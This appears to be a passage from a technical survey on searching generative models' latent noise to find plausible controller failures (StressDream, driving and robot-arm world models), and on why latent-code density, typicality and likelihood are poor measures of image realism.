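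Earlier work on image generators used the term "direct noise optimization" for this kind of search over the initial noise. Computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through 50 denoising steps, which is impractical for the driving model. Seo and colleagues instead take the gradient at the finished output and multiply it by a constant. They could try both methods on the robot-arm model, and only the shortcut raised the score. The exact gradient may have failed because of rounding errors and gradients that vanish over so many steps.

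StressDream subtracts three penalties from the score, each with its own weight:

- The length penalty is the same (‖z‖ − √d)² as before.
- The isotropy penalty starts by shuffling the code's numbers and cutting them into m blocks b₁, …, bₘ of k numbers each. It then forms the k-by-k matrix Σ̂ = (1/m) Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ, which should be close to the identity matrix I for a random code. The penalty is (1/k)‖Σ̂ − I‖², the sum of the squared differences over all entries divided by k, averaged over many shuffles.
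- The spectral penalty uses a Fourier transform, which splits each two-dimensional slice of the noise into patterns from smooth to fine. Random noise has about the same power at every scale. With p_b for the average power in frequency band b and p̄ for the mean over all B bands, the penalty is (1/B) Σ (p_b − p̄)².

If the code's length differs from √d by more than 3, the algorithm also projects the code back to the shell. Three simple codes of the right length show why one penalty isn't enough.

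| Code of length √d | Isotropy penalty | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every number is 1 | High | High |
| One number is √d, the rest are 0 | High | Zero |
| A random code in sorted order | Ordinary | High |

Seo and colleagues intend the isotropy penalty to discourage local patterns as well, but when averaged over shuffles, it depends only on which numbers the code contains, not on where they are. Only the spectral penalty depends on their arrangement.

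They also prove that random codes rarely incur large penalties. For isotropy, the average penalty of a random code with m blocks of k numbers is (k + 1)/m, which is small when m is much larger than k. The driving model has 921,600 noise dimensions in 4,800 blocks of 192, so its average is 0.04. The robot-arm model has 57,600 dimensions in 240 blocks of 240, so its average is about 1 and the proof's condition for a small penalty doesn't hold. More importantly, the proofs show only that random codes usually have low penalties, and a code can have low penalties without looking random.

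The search can also make noise too regular. In a small test model with 1,024 noise dimensions, the spectral penalty was 0.03 for ordinary random noise and 0.00 after a StressDream search. The penalty is lowest at a perfect value of the statistic, but real noise has an imperfect one, so this is a milder form of the density score's error. A tester can guard against it by computing the same statistic for, say, 10,000 random codes and finding the failing code's two-sided percentile among them. This works for any statistic, even one whose distribution has no known formula.

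### A car whose possible failures are known

The small model comes from a test in which Seo and colleagues knew the true dynamics. A simulated car moves at 1 metre per second, and the only control is how fast it turns. At each step it has a 20 per cent chance of turning the opposite way. It fails if it comes within 0.25 metres of the centre of the map. The researchers trained a video world model on 4,000 random drives, then took 5,000 new combinations of starting position and steering commands. For each combination, they ran the true dynamics 10,000 times and counted failure as possible if at least one run failed.

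The search with all three penalties found most of the possible failures and rarely reported one where the true dynamics produced none. Without the penalties, it reported many false failures. Sampling ten random futures and keeping the worst gave few false failures but missed many real ones.

For each method, they also measured how far the generated frames were from the training data. They used a separate model, trained to turn ordinary frames into Gaussian noise, which gives higher scores to more unusual frames.

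| Method | Strangeness of the frames |
|---|---|
| Random noise, no search | 167.1 |
| StressDream, all three penalties | 171.7 |
| Without the spectral penalty | 172.2 |
| Without the isotropy penalty | 187.3 |
| Without the length penalty | 206.1 |
| Without any penalty | 696.6 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 |

The length of the code matters most here, and the spectral penalty makes almost no difference to the frames. Classifier guidance, in the last row, does not change the initial noise but pushes the image towards failure during denoising. Its noise passed every check even as its frames became stranger, so tests on the code are informative only when the search works by changing the code.

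In this experiment, a failure may be possible even if none of 10,000 runs fails, because the true failure probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Some of the "false" failures may therefore be real but rare, and testers are often looking for rare failures.

StressDream's penalty checks the noise of each step separately, so it can miss a search that chooses an unlucky outcome at every step. A reversed turn has a probability of 1 in 5 at each step. If a crash needs reversed turns at 20 particular steps, its probability is about 1 in 10¹⁴, even though the noise at each step can look ordinary.

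### Driving and robot-arm videos

The evidence is less direct for the larger models because nobody knows the true set of possible outcomes. For driving, Seo and colleagues used a version of Vista further trained on data that included collisions. The model generates 25 frames of front-camera video. They tested it on 100 scenes with events such as a pedestrian crossing, and on 200 scenes just before a collision. Since a search can raise its own score without improving the video, they used a separate evaluation model to judge the results. Without the penalties, the videos matched the requested event less well and were of lower quality. Even with the penalties, quality fell slightly in the later steps of the search.

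Starting from a random code probably does much to keep the search among plausible codes. The published algorithm limits each step to 1 unit, so a 20-step search ends within about 20 units of its random starting code, while two random codes are typically about 1,360 units apart. The penalties are still necessary, because a move of 20 units straight outwards would put the code 28 standard deviations outside the shell.

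The original Vista had not trained on collisions, and the search could not steer it into generating one. Even with steering, its videos matched the request less well than unsteered videos from the retrained model. In one example, the other car vanished when it should have hit the camera car. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that their method stays within what the generator has learned. The example is also a concern for testers, because a vanishing car is plainly unrealistic and appeared even though the search had kept the noise close to the prior.

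The robot-arm experiment used a model called Ctrl-World and six tasks, such as pouring coffee beans without spilling any. It tested whether the model, given the first images and the robot's actions from 100 recorded failed attempts, would predict the failures. People judged the generated videos. Recall, the share of real failures that the videos showed, rose from 54 per cent with ordinary random generation to 94 per cent with StressDream.

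Recall alone isn't enough, since a model that always predicted failure would score 100 per cent. StressDream predicted failure for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these were risky and had succeeded by luck, which is reasonable but hard to check without knowing the true dynamics. Better evidence comes from retraining the robot's controller with a tenth of the usual weight on demonstrations that StressDream could turn into failures. The success rate on the real robot rose from 39 to 71 per cent, and on every task the new controller beat one trained with equal weights. The predicted failures therefore contained useful information about real risk, although this doesn't establish how probable any of them was.

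### Why no list of statistics is complete

Every test or penalty reduces a code of many thousands of numbers to a few summary statistics. An optimizer can change the code in an enormous number of ways without changing those statistics.

An example is easy to build for Vista, whose code has 921,600 numbers forming 25 frames of noise that are independent under the prior. We can draw a random code and rearrange the numbers within each slice of each frame so that the largest is in the same place as in the first frame, as is the second largest, and so on. The code still contains the same numbers, so its density, length, Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value and average isotropy penalty don't change. Each frame also still has the spectrum of ordinary noise. But all 25 frames now contain nearly the same pattern, which the prior would essentially never produce.

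If a tester added a check for correlation between frames, the optimizer could exploit something else. The tester can't check every statistic, because every code is extreme by some measure, such as its component along its own direction. A statistic is therefore evidence only if the tester chose it before looking at the code.

A tester also should not want codes that are ordinary in every respect. In the earlier example, the controller fails only when one component is unusually large, so a penalty on that component would remove the failure along with the unusual noise.

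The practical defence is to keep some statistics out of the search and use them to check the code afterwards. Once a search has optimized a penalty, a good value of that penalty is weak evidence that the code is ordinary. After a StressDream search, for example, a tester could apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and measure the correlation between frames. The same precaution applies to the scoring model, because Seo and colleagues found that the vision-language model's score sometimes rose without any meaningful change in the video.

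## Why the density of a code is not the density of the image

The scores and tests described so far all use the latent code. But a controller fails on an image, and a tester who calls a failure plausible usually means that the image is plausible. A code's density can differ greatly from its image's because the generator spreads codes apart in some places and packs them together in others.

### Stretching and squeezing

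Start with a generator that is fully reversible, such as a normalizing flow. It turns a tiny cube of codes around z into a tiny slanted box of images. The box holds the same probability as the cube but has a different volume. The ratio of the two volumes is |det J(z)|, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. The density of the image is therefore

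p_image(G(z)) = p(z) / |det J(z)|.

Many generators turn a short code into a much larger image. The taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues turns two numbers into 128 pixels, so for a given aircraft state its images form a curved two-dimensional sheet in a 128-dimensional space. Its Jacobian has 128 rows and 2 columns, and such a matrix has no determinant. But a tiny square of codes still becomes a tiny parallelogram on the sheet, and geometry gives the ratio of their areas as √det(JᵀJ). The general formula is

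p_image(G(z)) = p(z) / √det(J(z)ᵀJ(z)).

This density is per unit of area on the sheet, not per unit of volume in the space of all images. When J is square, the formula reduces to the previous one. If several codes give the same image, their contributions add.

For example, a toy generator could turn a single code number z into two pixels with values z and eᶻ. The codes −1 and 1 have the same length, so they have the same latent density score. The stretching factor is √(1 + e²ᶻ), which is 1.07 at −1 and 2.90 at 1. The density of the image made by code 1 is therefore lower by a factor of e, a difference of exactly 1 nat in log density.

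Small differences in stretching multiply across dimensions. Suppose a generator with 128 code numbers stretches every direction 10 per cent more around one code than around another. The extra stretching lowers the first image's log density by 128 · log 1.1, or about 12 nats, relative to the second's. The latent log densities of random codes have a standard deviation of 8 nats, so this difference can easily reverse a ranking based on the codes.

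A tester can compute the factor for a code of 128 numbers by differentiating the generator once for each number. For the driving model that Seo and colleagues searched, the same calculation would need 921,600 derivatives of a long chain of denoising steps.

### Two generators that make the same images

The latent density score depends on which code the generator happens to assign to each image. This is a stronger objection than the need to correct for stretching, which by itself might suggest that the score roughly approximates something meaningful.

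Take a generator whose code is a single Gaussian number. Let Φ(z) be the quantile of the code z, meaning the share of random codes below it. Give each image a new code by adding one half to its quantile, wrapping round from 1 to 0, and converting back:

z′ = Φ⁻¹((Φ(z) + ½) mod 1).

The quantile of a random code is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both before and after the shift, so the new codes also follow the standard Gaussian. A second generator that uses the new codes produces every image exactly as often as the first, so nobody could tell the two apart from their output.

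| Old code | Old quantile | New quantile | New code | Change in score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.504 | 0.004 | −2.65 | −3.5 |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.341 | −0.41 | +0.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.977 | 0.477 | −0.06 | +2.0 |

The image in the first row scores almost as high as possible under the first generator. Under the second, its code is as far out as −2.65 and its score is 3.5 nats lower, although the image and its frequency are the same.

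Suppose the controller fails on every image whose code in the first generator is above 2. These images make up 2.3 per cent of either generator's output. With the first generator, a search for the most likely failure returns the image at code 2, the mildest failure. With the second, the failing codes lie between −0.06 and 0, and the densest are those closest to 0, whose images the first generator made from its most extreme codes. The search therefore returns the opposite end of the failure region. The distance from code 0 to the nearest failure also drops from 2 to almost 0. The failure probability stays at 2.3 per cent because it depends only on how much of the prior's probability leads to failure, so computing it requires no Jacobian.

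The two-sided percentile has the same weakness. A 128-dimensional code whose numbers are all 1 or −1 has a squared length of 128, which is typical for a random code. If we relabel every coordinate as above, the numbers become −0.41 or 0.41 and the squared length falls to about 21, which is smaller than that of almost any random code.

### Does the relabeling have to be so violent?

The shift by one half is flawed as a model of real generators because it is discontinuous. Two old codes just below and just above 0 give nearly the same image, but their new codes are at opposite ends of the Gaussian. Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so training would not produce a generator with such a jump.

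In one dimension, a continuous, reversible relabeling of the codes that preserves their Gaussian distribution cannot change the score, because it must either leave every code alone or flip every sign. In two or more dimensions, such a relabeling can change the score. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for any two points there is a continuous relabeling that preserves the whole distribution and exchanges the densities of those points.

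Their construction is easy to follow for the two-dimensional codes (0, 0) and (2, 0):

1. Replace each coordinate by its quantile. Random codes now fill a square evenly, and the two codes are at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.977, 0.5).
2. Draw a circle around their midpoint. Each code is 0.239 from the midpoint, and the nearest edge of the square is 0.261 away, so a circle that contains both codes fits inside.
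3. Rotate the points inside the circle, by half a turn at distance 0.239 and by less and less further out, until the rotation reaches zero at the edge of the circle. The two codes change places, and the square is still evenly filled because rotation preserves area.
4. Convert the quantiles back to Gaussian numbers.

The image that the code (0, 0) used to make now comes from (2, 0), and its score is 2 nats lower. If the two points are too close to an edge for a circle to fit, Le Lan and Dinh first stretch the square.

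This relabeling is continuous but steep. The rotation drops from half a turn to zero across a ring only 0.022 wide, so the new generator's images would change very quickly there. Training may well not produce such generators, since networks tend to learn smooth functions more easily than sharply twisted ones.

How strongly training favours one assignment of codes to images over another depends on the kind of generator. In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator receives only images, so it can't distinguish two assignments that produce the same distribution of images. The likelihood that a normalizing flow maximises is also the same for both, because it includes the Jacobian. A variational autoencoder gives each image a narrow Gaussian of codes, so its training penalises assignments that give similar images distant codes. In a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, the training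 images and the way noise is added to them determine, in principle, which noise leads to which image.

The score can therefore be informative in practice, and testers do find regularities, such as blurred or cartoon-like images at high density. But this information comes from the architecture and training procedure as well as the images. A tester who finds that the score works for one generator has to check it again after retraining, even if the new generator's images look just as good.

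### Switching to the density of the image

Dividing the density of a code by the generator's stretching factor at that code gives a density for the image that doesn't depend on which code the generator assigns to it. In the one-dimensional example, the density at the new code −2.65 is 34 times lower than at the old code 0.01, but the new generator's stretching factor there is also 34 times smaller than the old generator's at 0.01, so the image has the same density under both generators.

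However, the density of an image depends on how the computer stores images. Suppose one tester records the brightness of each pixel in the 128-pixel taxi pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another records its square. The squares contain the same information, but squaring packs dark values together and spreads bright ones apart. Compare a picture with a brightness of 0.1 everywhere to one with 0.9 everywhere. Switching to squares raises the log density of the dark picture relative to the bright one by log 9 per pixel, or 281 nats in total. So the choice of file format could decide whether a failure at dusk or one at noon has the higher density. (This calculation applies to models that give a density in the full space of pixel values, as flows do.)

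Le Lan and Dinh generalise this point. For practically any ranking of images, they show how to construct a reversible way of storing the images so that their density follows that ranking. They conclude that an anomaly detection method should give the same answer however the data are stored, and that methods based on density alone can't do this.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that ordinary image formats are arbitrary too, not just contrived ones, because they depend on how manufacturers tune sensors and on how software compresses the range of brightness or shrinks the image. They also give an example that needs no unusual format. In a set of coloured pixels, nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones, so black and white have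 about the same density. A density threshold picks out only the grey pixels, even though a viewer would pick out the white ones as unusual.

The arguments of Le Lan and Dinh apply even to a perfect model of the data, which matters because people often blame poor models when density fails. The best-known failure involves models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Several groups found that such models can assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Le Lan and Dinh mention concurrent work that attributes this failure to estimation errors, assuming that the two kinds of photograph don't overlap. Their own argument allows for such errors but implies that correcting them would not be enough to make density a reliable measure.

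### A good likelihood does not guarantee good images

Testers may also hope that a generator with a high likelihood on real images will produce realistic ones. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, give a short argument against this, which they credit to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Let p be the density of an excellent model and q that of a terrible one, such as white noise. Build a mixture that uses the excellent model 1 per cent of the time:

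0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x).

The mixture's density is never less than 0.01 p(x), so the log-likelihood of any real image falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, whereas different models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats. A small colour photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, so the loss is at most 0.0015 nats per number. The mixture therefore still scores very well on log-likelihood, although 99 per cent of its images are noise.

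If q reproduces training photographs instead of noise, the mixture makes convincing images 99 per cent of the time, and its log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. A model that only reproduces stored photographs makes perfect images but gives new ones a very low likelihood.

The argument is about a model's average score on real images, not its ranking of single images. In the mixture with noise, a real photograph would still normally have a much higher density than a noise image, so density would rank the two correctly. But if a controller were tested with this mixture, 99 per cent of its frames would be noise. A published likelihood is therefore no reason to trust the images a generator produces from random codes, or a failure probability computed from them.

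Measurements on real generators also show that a model can score better on image quality but worse on likelihood. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) compared the likelihoods of several models with their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the features of generated images differ from those of real ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial network StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than the diffusion model DDPM++ (1.88 against 2.92), but its log-likelihood was about 9,100 nats per image worse. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes the relation between FID and likelihood as imperfect.

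Scores other than likelihood can also be poor guides to quality when they are computed from raw pixels. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) generated 12,000 images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and compared several ways of choosing the best 10,000. One was the earlier method BayesDiff, which estimates the model's uncertainty about an image's pixels. Keeping the images with the lowest uncertainty gave an FID of 11.20, hardly better than the 11.31 of a random selection. Keeping the images whose features were closest to those of real images gave 9.76. BayesDiff mostly favoured images with clear backgrounds, which Jazbec and colleagues attribute to its use of pixels.

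### Why typicality isn't enough either

Neither a high density nor a typical one captures an image's realism, as Theis (2024) explains in *What makes an image realistic?* A tester could still ask for images of typical density instead of high density, which was the earlier remedy for codes that were too dense, but the same objection would apply.

If a program simulates a coin with a very slight bias towards heads, its most probable output is an unbroken run of heads, which anyone would take for a bug. So high probability doesn't make an output realistic. If the coin is exactly fair, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so the unbroken run is as typical as any other and typicality can't rule it out. Theis regards typicality as necessary for realism but not sufficient.

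He argues that both measures answer the wrong question. They start by assuming that the image came from the distribution P and then report how probable or typical it would be. A tester wants to know whether it came from P at all, and this depends on how well other explanations account for it. Theis therefore proposes a score that compares P with the alternatives:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The first term is 128 bits for any sequence of 128 fair coin tosses. A very short program can print 128 heads, so that sequence gets a high U and counts as unrealistic. A random sequence usually has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is close to zero. The constant codes that produced failed images for Bodin and colleagues would also get a high U, although their norm was typical.

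This score also solves the problem that every code is extreme by some measure. Theis calls U a universal critic because it combines all the tests a computer could carry out and gives less weight to those with longer descriptions. A test for "all numbers equal" is short, so it gets a large weight. A test for the exact direction of one random code takes about as many bits to describe as the code itself, so its small weight cancels whatever it would have detected.

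Nobody can compute K(x) exactly, so the score has to be approximated. Theis points to a working approximation by Serrà and colleagues, who replaced K(x) with the size of the image file after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG. With this change, the failures on unfamiliar datasets virtually disappeared. Simple pictures have a high likelihood but also compress well, so the subtraction removes much of the advantage they get from being simple. Theis leaves open whether such a score would stay reliable when a search optimises it directly, as would happen if a tester used it as a penalty.

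Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz have since applied this idea to image compression in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025). They define a critic as any score δ for which the average of 2^δ(x) over real draws is at most 1, so under any critic, the probability that a real draw scores 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million. One of their critics measures the longest run of heads in a sequence of coin tosses. People who invent "random" sequences tend to make this run too short.

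They also object to defining realism by comparing whole distributions, because people judge the images in front of them. For example, a viewer could not tell natural photographs from ones drawn repeatedly from a huge fixed collection. Theis points out that viewers notice more when they see several images. A generator that always returns the same excellent photograph passes any test of single images, but a person would notice the repetition by the second or third image. Testers reviewing failures should therefore look at a batch as well as at each image, because a search may keep returning the same odd cloud without any single picture looking suspicious.

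### Real photographs can be atypical for the generator

All these scores compare the image with a distribution P. A tester wants P to be the distribution of images the camera would take, but usually has only the generator's distribution. Friedman and Weiss found that the two distributions can differ greatly even when the generated images look excellent.

A search for codes that would reproduce given images usually found an almost identical copy when the network had generated the image itself. For training photographs, the error was about ten times larger, and the closest match to a photograph of a bird was often a realistic picture of a different bird. A tester therefore can't reliably score a real camera image by looking up its code in such a generator.

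They then measured likelihood, after adding a little Gaussian noise to each generated image. Without the noise, an adversarial network's images lie on a low-dimensional surface, and any real photograph off that surface has zero density. A network trained only on photographs of herons gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers and of a single colour than to new photographs of herons. Its likelihoods were generally higher for images with large flat areas.

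To test typicality, Friedman and Weiss calculated the average log-likelihood of sets of 50 generated images and found the range that contained 95 per cent of these averages. The average for training photographs was outside this range for every network they studied. In some cases, images of house numbers were closer to the range than the training photographs were.

These likelihoods are estimated lower bounds on the true values, and the results depend on the added noise. The study also covers only adversarial networks, so its findings may not hold for diffusion models. But it is a serious warning about using a generator's own typical set to judge realism, because such a test could reject a genuine photograph of the runway and accept an image that no runway camera would take.

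### Comparing two images of the same scene

Density is more useful when compared between two models. Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing an image's density under one model by its density under a second model, which describes the alternatives. Changing the image's format multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The tester still has to choose the second model, which amounts to deciding what an unrealistic image would look like.

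Another option is to compare two versions of one image under the same model. Fukiage tested this in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) with 25 image and video generators, using their average prediction error as a stand-in for negative log-likelihood. People rated how natural each image looked. Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth of a face upside down in one task, and in the other mirrored part of a rendered scene so that its shadows, reflections or lighting no longer matched.

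| Correlation with human ratings | Faces | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Difference within each pair, median generator | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Difference within each pair, best generator | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Median after removing average differences between conditions | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The errors for single images had almost no relation to the ratings, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24. Removing a shadow could lower the error while making the scene physically wrong. Subtracting the original's error removes the influence of the scene's content and complexity. Mirroring part of a picture also keeps nearly all its pixel values, so storing squared brightness instead of brightness would change both log densities by almost the same amount.

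The last row of the table is the fairest guide for a tester. The correlation for faces is high partly because both people and generators react much more strongly to altered features when the face is upright than when it is upside down. Within a single condition, people and generators agree, but only moderately. The generators also barely reacted to reflections of slightly the wrong colour, which people objected to strongly.

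The natural comparison for an image that causes a controller failure is a passing image of the same aircraft position in similar weather. The tester could then attribute a large difference in density to whatever changed between the two images. The tester still has to look at the change, because a fresh skid mark and a rendering error could lower the density by the same amount.

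## What images lie at high density in each kind of generator

The images that high-density codes produce follow patterns that come from training and differ between the four kinds of generator, but nothing guarantees that these images are good. An adversarial network's highest-density codes often give clean, ordinary-looking images, while a diffusion model's images tend to lose detail as the density of their codes rises.

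### Truncation in adversarial networks

The best evidence for the density score comes from truncation, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced with BigGAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They trained the network on standard Gaussian codes, but when generating images they redrew any number in the code whose magnitude exceeded a threshold. This immediately improved the FID and the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. Lower thresholds made individual images look better but reduced the variety across images.

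Truncation also moves codes towards the origin. The table gives the calculated effect on a 128-number code at the thresholds that Brock and colleagues illustrate.

| Threshold | Average squared length | Gain in latent density score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 0 |
| 2 | 99 | 14 |
| 1 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 59 |
| 0.04 | 0.07 | 64 |

In BigGAN, a higher density score goes with better individual images, which counts against using the two-sided percentile as a test of realism. A code truncated at 1 is shorter than all but about 2 in 10¹⁶ random codes, yet its image tends to look better than an ordinary one. The percentile does correctly indicate that normal sampling would almost never produce such a code.

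As the threshold nears zero, the FID improves a little and then gets much worse because the images lose variety. The Inception Score keeps rising because a lack of variety within a class doesn't lower it. *LOGAN* (2019) plots both measures for BigGAN's successor and for a new network, and the Inception Score reaches about 260 under strong truncation. Real photographs score 233, according to Brock and colleagues. Generated images can't be more realistic than photographs, so at this end of the scale the score must be measuring something other than realism, probably how typical each picture is of its class.

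Truncation doesn't work for some networks. Several of the larger BigGAN models produced oversaturated images from truncated codes. Truncation worked for only 16 per cent of the models after ordinary training, compared with 60 per cent when training included a penalty that encourages a smoother generator.

A different form of truncation works on StyleGAN, which first converts the random code into an intermediate code. Moving the intermediate code towards its average removes virtually all visible artefacts, according to *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020), but again reduces variety. In the same study, when the intermediate codes were transformed to follow a Gaussian, the codes that gave artefacts lay in its tails. They had unusually large values along certain principal components, which are directions in which the codes vary together.

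This complicates failure searches, which also look for codes with extreme values in particular directions. In the earlier 128-dimensional example, the code for a typical failure has an ordinary length but a component of about 4.2 in the failing direction. If that direction also produces artefacts, the controller may be failing because of them.

Truncating every code to avoid artefacts would also hide real failures. In the example, a threshold of 2 makes the failure impossible if the failing direction involves only one number in the code, and more than ten times rarer if the direction is spread evenly over all 128.

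### Good and bad images at the same code length

White illustrates his warning about straight-line interpolation with DCGAN, an early adversarial network. The images look weak halfway along a straight line between two codes. They look better along a great circle, the shortest path over a sphere's surface, which keeps the code's length constant.

The midpoint of two random codes has about half the usual squared length, and truncation at 1.4 shortens codes about as much. Length alone therefore can't explain why BigGAN's images improve with truncation while DCGAN's get worse at the midpoint. White's evidence is limited, because he judged the images by eye and this DCGAN had a uniform prior, under which the midpoint has no higher density than the two codes.

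Struski, Tabor and colleagues (2019), in *Realism Index*, report the same weakness in another adversarial network, which they chose because its codes near the origin gave poor images. They point out that training almost never includes codes that close to the origin, so images there may or may not be realistic.

Image quality can also vary when the length, and hence the density, stays fixed. Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues studied this in *Diamond in the rough* (2021), mainly with PGAN, which rescales every code to the same length before using it. Halving every number in a 512-number PGAN code therefore raises the latent density score by about 192 nats without changing the image, and a search that rewards density could raise its score this way.

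Their method finds better images by moving around the sphere:

1. Draw a random code and generate its image.
2. Search for a second code of about the same length that gives nearly the same image.
3. Continue along the great circle from the first code through the second.

With a PGAN trained on faces, the two codes were on average 25 units apart, not much less than the 32 units between unrelated codes. Moving 25 units in other directions gave very different faces. Along the great circle, the face became clearer until it reached what Wen and colleagues call a protoimage, a clean face that looks like an average of many others. Beyond that point, the face became a different person's and the quality fell again. All the codes on this path have the same density, so good and bad images get the same density score.

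The table gives the FID for ordinary codes, for truncated codes and for codes moved towards a protoimage. Lower is better.

| Generator and images | Ordinary | Truncated | Towards a protoimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGAN, faces | 12.09 | 11.84 | 11.69 |
| PGAN, churches | 10.70 | 10.65 | 10.56 |
| WGAN-GP, faces | 58.53 | 58.36 | 57.38 |

The gains are small, and the last two columns give the best result from a range of settings, which makes both methods look better than they are. But FID also penalises lost variety, so single images may have improved more than the scores show. For PGAN, the truncation gains must come from the change in the codes' direction, since the network undoes any change in their length.

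Protoimages also resemble the majority of the training data. The face protoimages all showed women, who are more common than men in that dataset, and the church protoimages all showed white churches. If a runway generator behaved the same way, its protoimages would show the most common surface and weather, but testers often look for rare conditions.

### Averages and gaps in variational autoencoders

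In a variational autoencoder, codes near the origin can give blurred images because the decoder averages several training images. The encoder gives each image xᵢ a narrow Gaussian cloud of codes with density qᵢ(z). Where clouds overlap, the same code could have come from several images. If training minimises squared error, the best output is their weighted average:

G(z) = Σ wᵢ(z) xᵢ, where wᵢ(z) = qᵢ(z) / Σⱼ qⱼ(z).

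Suppose a one-number code records only whether a painted dash is in view. The cloud for the picture with a dash is centred on 1 and the cloud for the picture without one on −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. At code 1, the best decoder draws the dash at 99.97 per cent of full contrast. At code 0, where the prior is densest, it weights the two pictures equally and draws a dash at half contrast, which appears in neither training picture.

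The training penalty for clouds that differ from the prior encourages this kind of overlap. But the blurring may not occur if the clouds are narrow and far apart, because the decoder is then trained on almost no points near the origin, and its output there depends on how the network interpolates between the clouds.

White calls such gaps dead zones, meaning regions that have some probability under the prior but correspond to no training image. He attributes them to latent spaces with more dimensions than the data need, and concludes that codes drawn from the prior don't always give images that look like the training data. He suggests measuring how far the codes of real images depart from the prior, but leaves this to future work. He also mentions that autoencoder images tend to be blurry, but doesn't measure how the blur depends on a code's distance from the origin.

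A tester with access to the encoder can check for gaps directly:

1. Encode a few thousand camera images and draw one code from each cloud.
2. Measure the distance from the failing code to the nearest of these codes.
3. Do the same for camera images that were not in the first set.

If the failing code is much farther from its nearest neighbour than the codes of the new camera images are from theirs, it probably lies in a gap. The density score can't detect gaps because they can occur at any distance from the origin.

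White also found a direction in latent space that controls blur. He encoded a large set of faces and blurred copies of the same faces, then subtracted one average code from the other. Shifting codes along this direction made the decoded faces sharper. His first direction, based on people's labels of which photographs were blurry, also brightened the faces, apparently because people tend to label dark photographs as blurry. A tester could find a blur direction for a runway generator in the same way and measure how far a search has moved the failing code along it.

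### Flows and the realism index

If a flow changes volume by the same factor for every image, ranking images by the density of their codes gives the same order as ranking them by their own density. In Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), two of the three kinds of layer meet this condition, and the third, the coupling layer, doesn't change volume in its simpler, additive form. The two rankings therefore agree for a Glow with only additive coupling layers and a standard Gaussian prior. They can differ with the more flexible affine coupling layers, which trained faster in the paper's experiments.

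There is some evidence that moderately shorter codes, which have higher prior density, give better Glow images, although density does not measure realism even when the rankings agree. Kingma and Dhariwal show samples at a temperature of 0.7, which usually means drawing the codes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1. *Variational Autoencoders with Normalizing Flow Decoders* (2020) describes lowering the temperature as a way to improve image quality, but notes that it greatly reduces variety and so worsens the FID. The study avoids much of this loss by using a flow only to sharpen the output of a variational autoencoder, which supplies the variety. A temperature of 0.5 worked best for that flow.

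A temperature of 0.7 is a large change in high dimensions. A 256 by 256 pixel colour picture has 196,608 numbers, so its code normally has a length of about 443. At this temperature the length falls to about 310, nearly 190 standard deviations below the mean.

Struski and colleagues turn the density into a realism index between 0 and 1, defined as the share of random codes whose density is no higher than that of the code in question. For a standard Gaussian, this is the share of random codes that are at least as long:

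ri(z) = 1 − F ≈ ½ + ½ erf(√(d − ½) − ‖z‖).

F is the share of shorter codes, as in the two-sided percentile, and erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. The index uses only one tail, so it penalises only long codes. The three failures scored earlier, with squared lengths of 40, 130 and 200 in 128 dimensions, have indices of almost exactly 1, 0.43 and 0.00005, and the zero code has an index of exactly 1.

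The formula relies on the assumption that codes with higher density give more realistic images. Struski and colleagues cite only Glow as evidence, and the adversarial network with poor images near the origin contradicts the assumption. For that network, they replaced the density of the code with a score based on image features. They also note that the index barely changes along most of a straight line between two random codes. The index would therefore give the weak images at White's midpoints a score of nearly 1.

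### The densest images of a diffusion model

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. Their results concern the density of the image, not the density of its code. Their high-density sampler works like this:

1. Draw ordinary random noise.
2. Denoise it in the usual way down to a chosen noise level.
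3. Finish denoising with the equation that a stochastic sampler uses, but leave out the fresh noise that it would add at each step.

The third step works because every sampler pulls the image towards denser regions. A stochastic sampler offsets this pull with fresh noise. A deterministic sampler adds no noise and pulls half as hard. The high-density sampler pulls as hard as the stochastic one but adds no noise, so it ends at an image with unusually high density.

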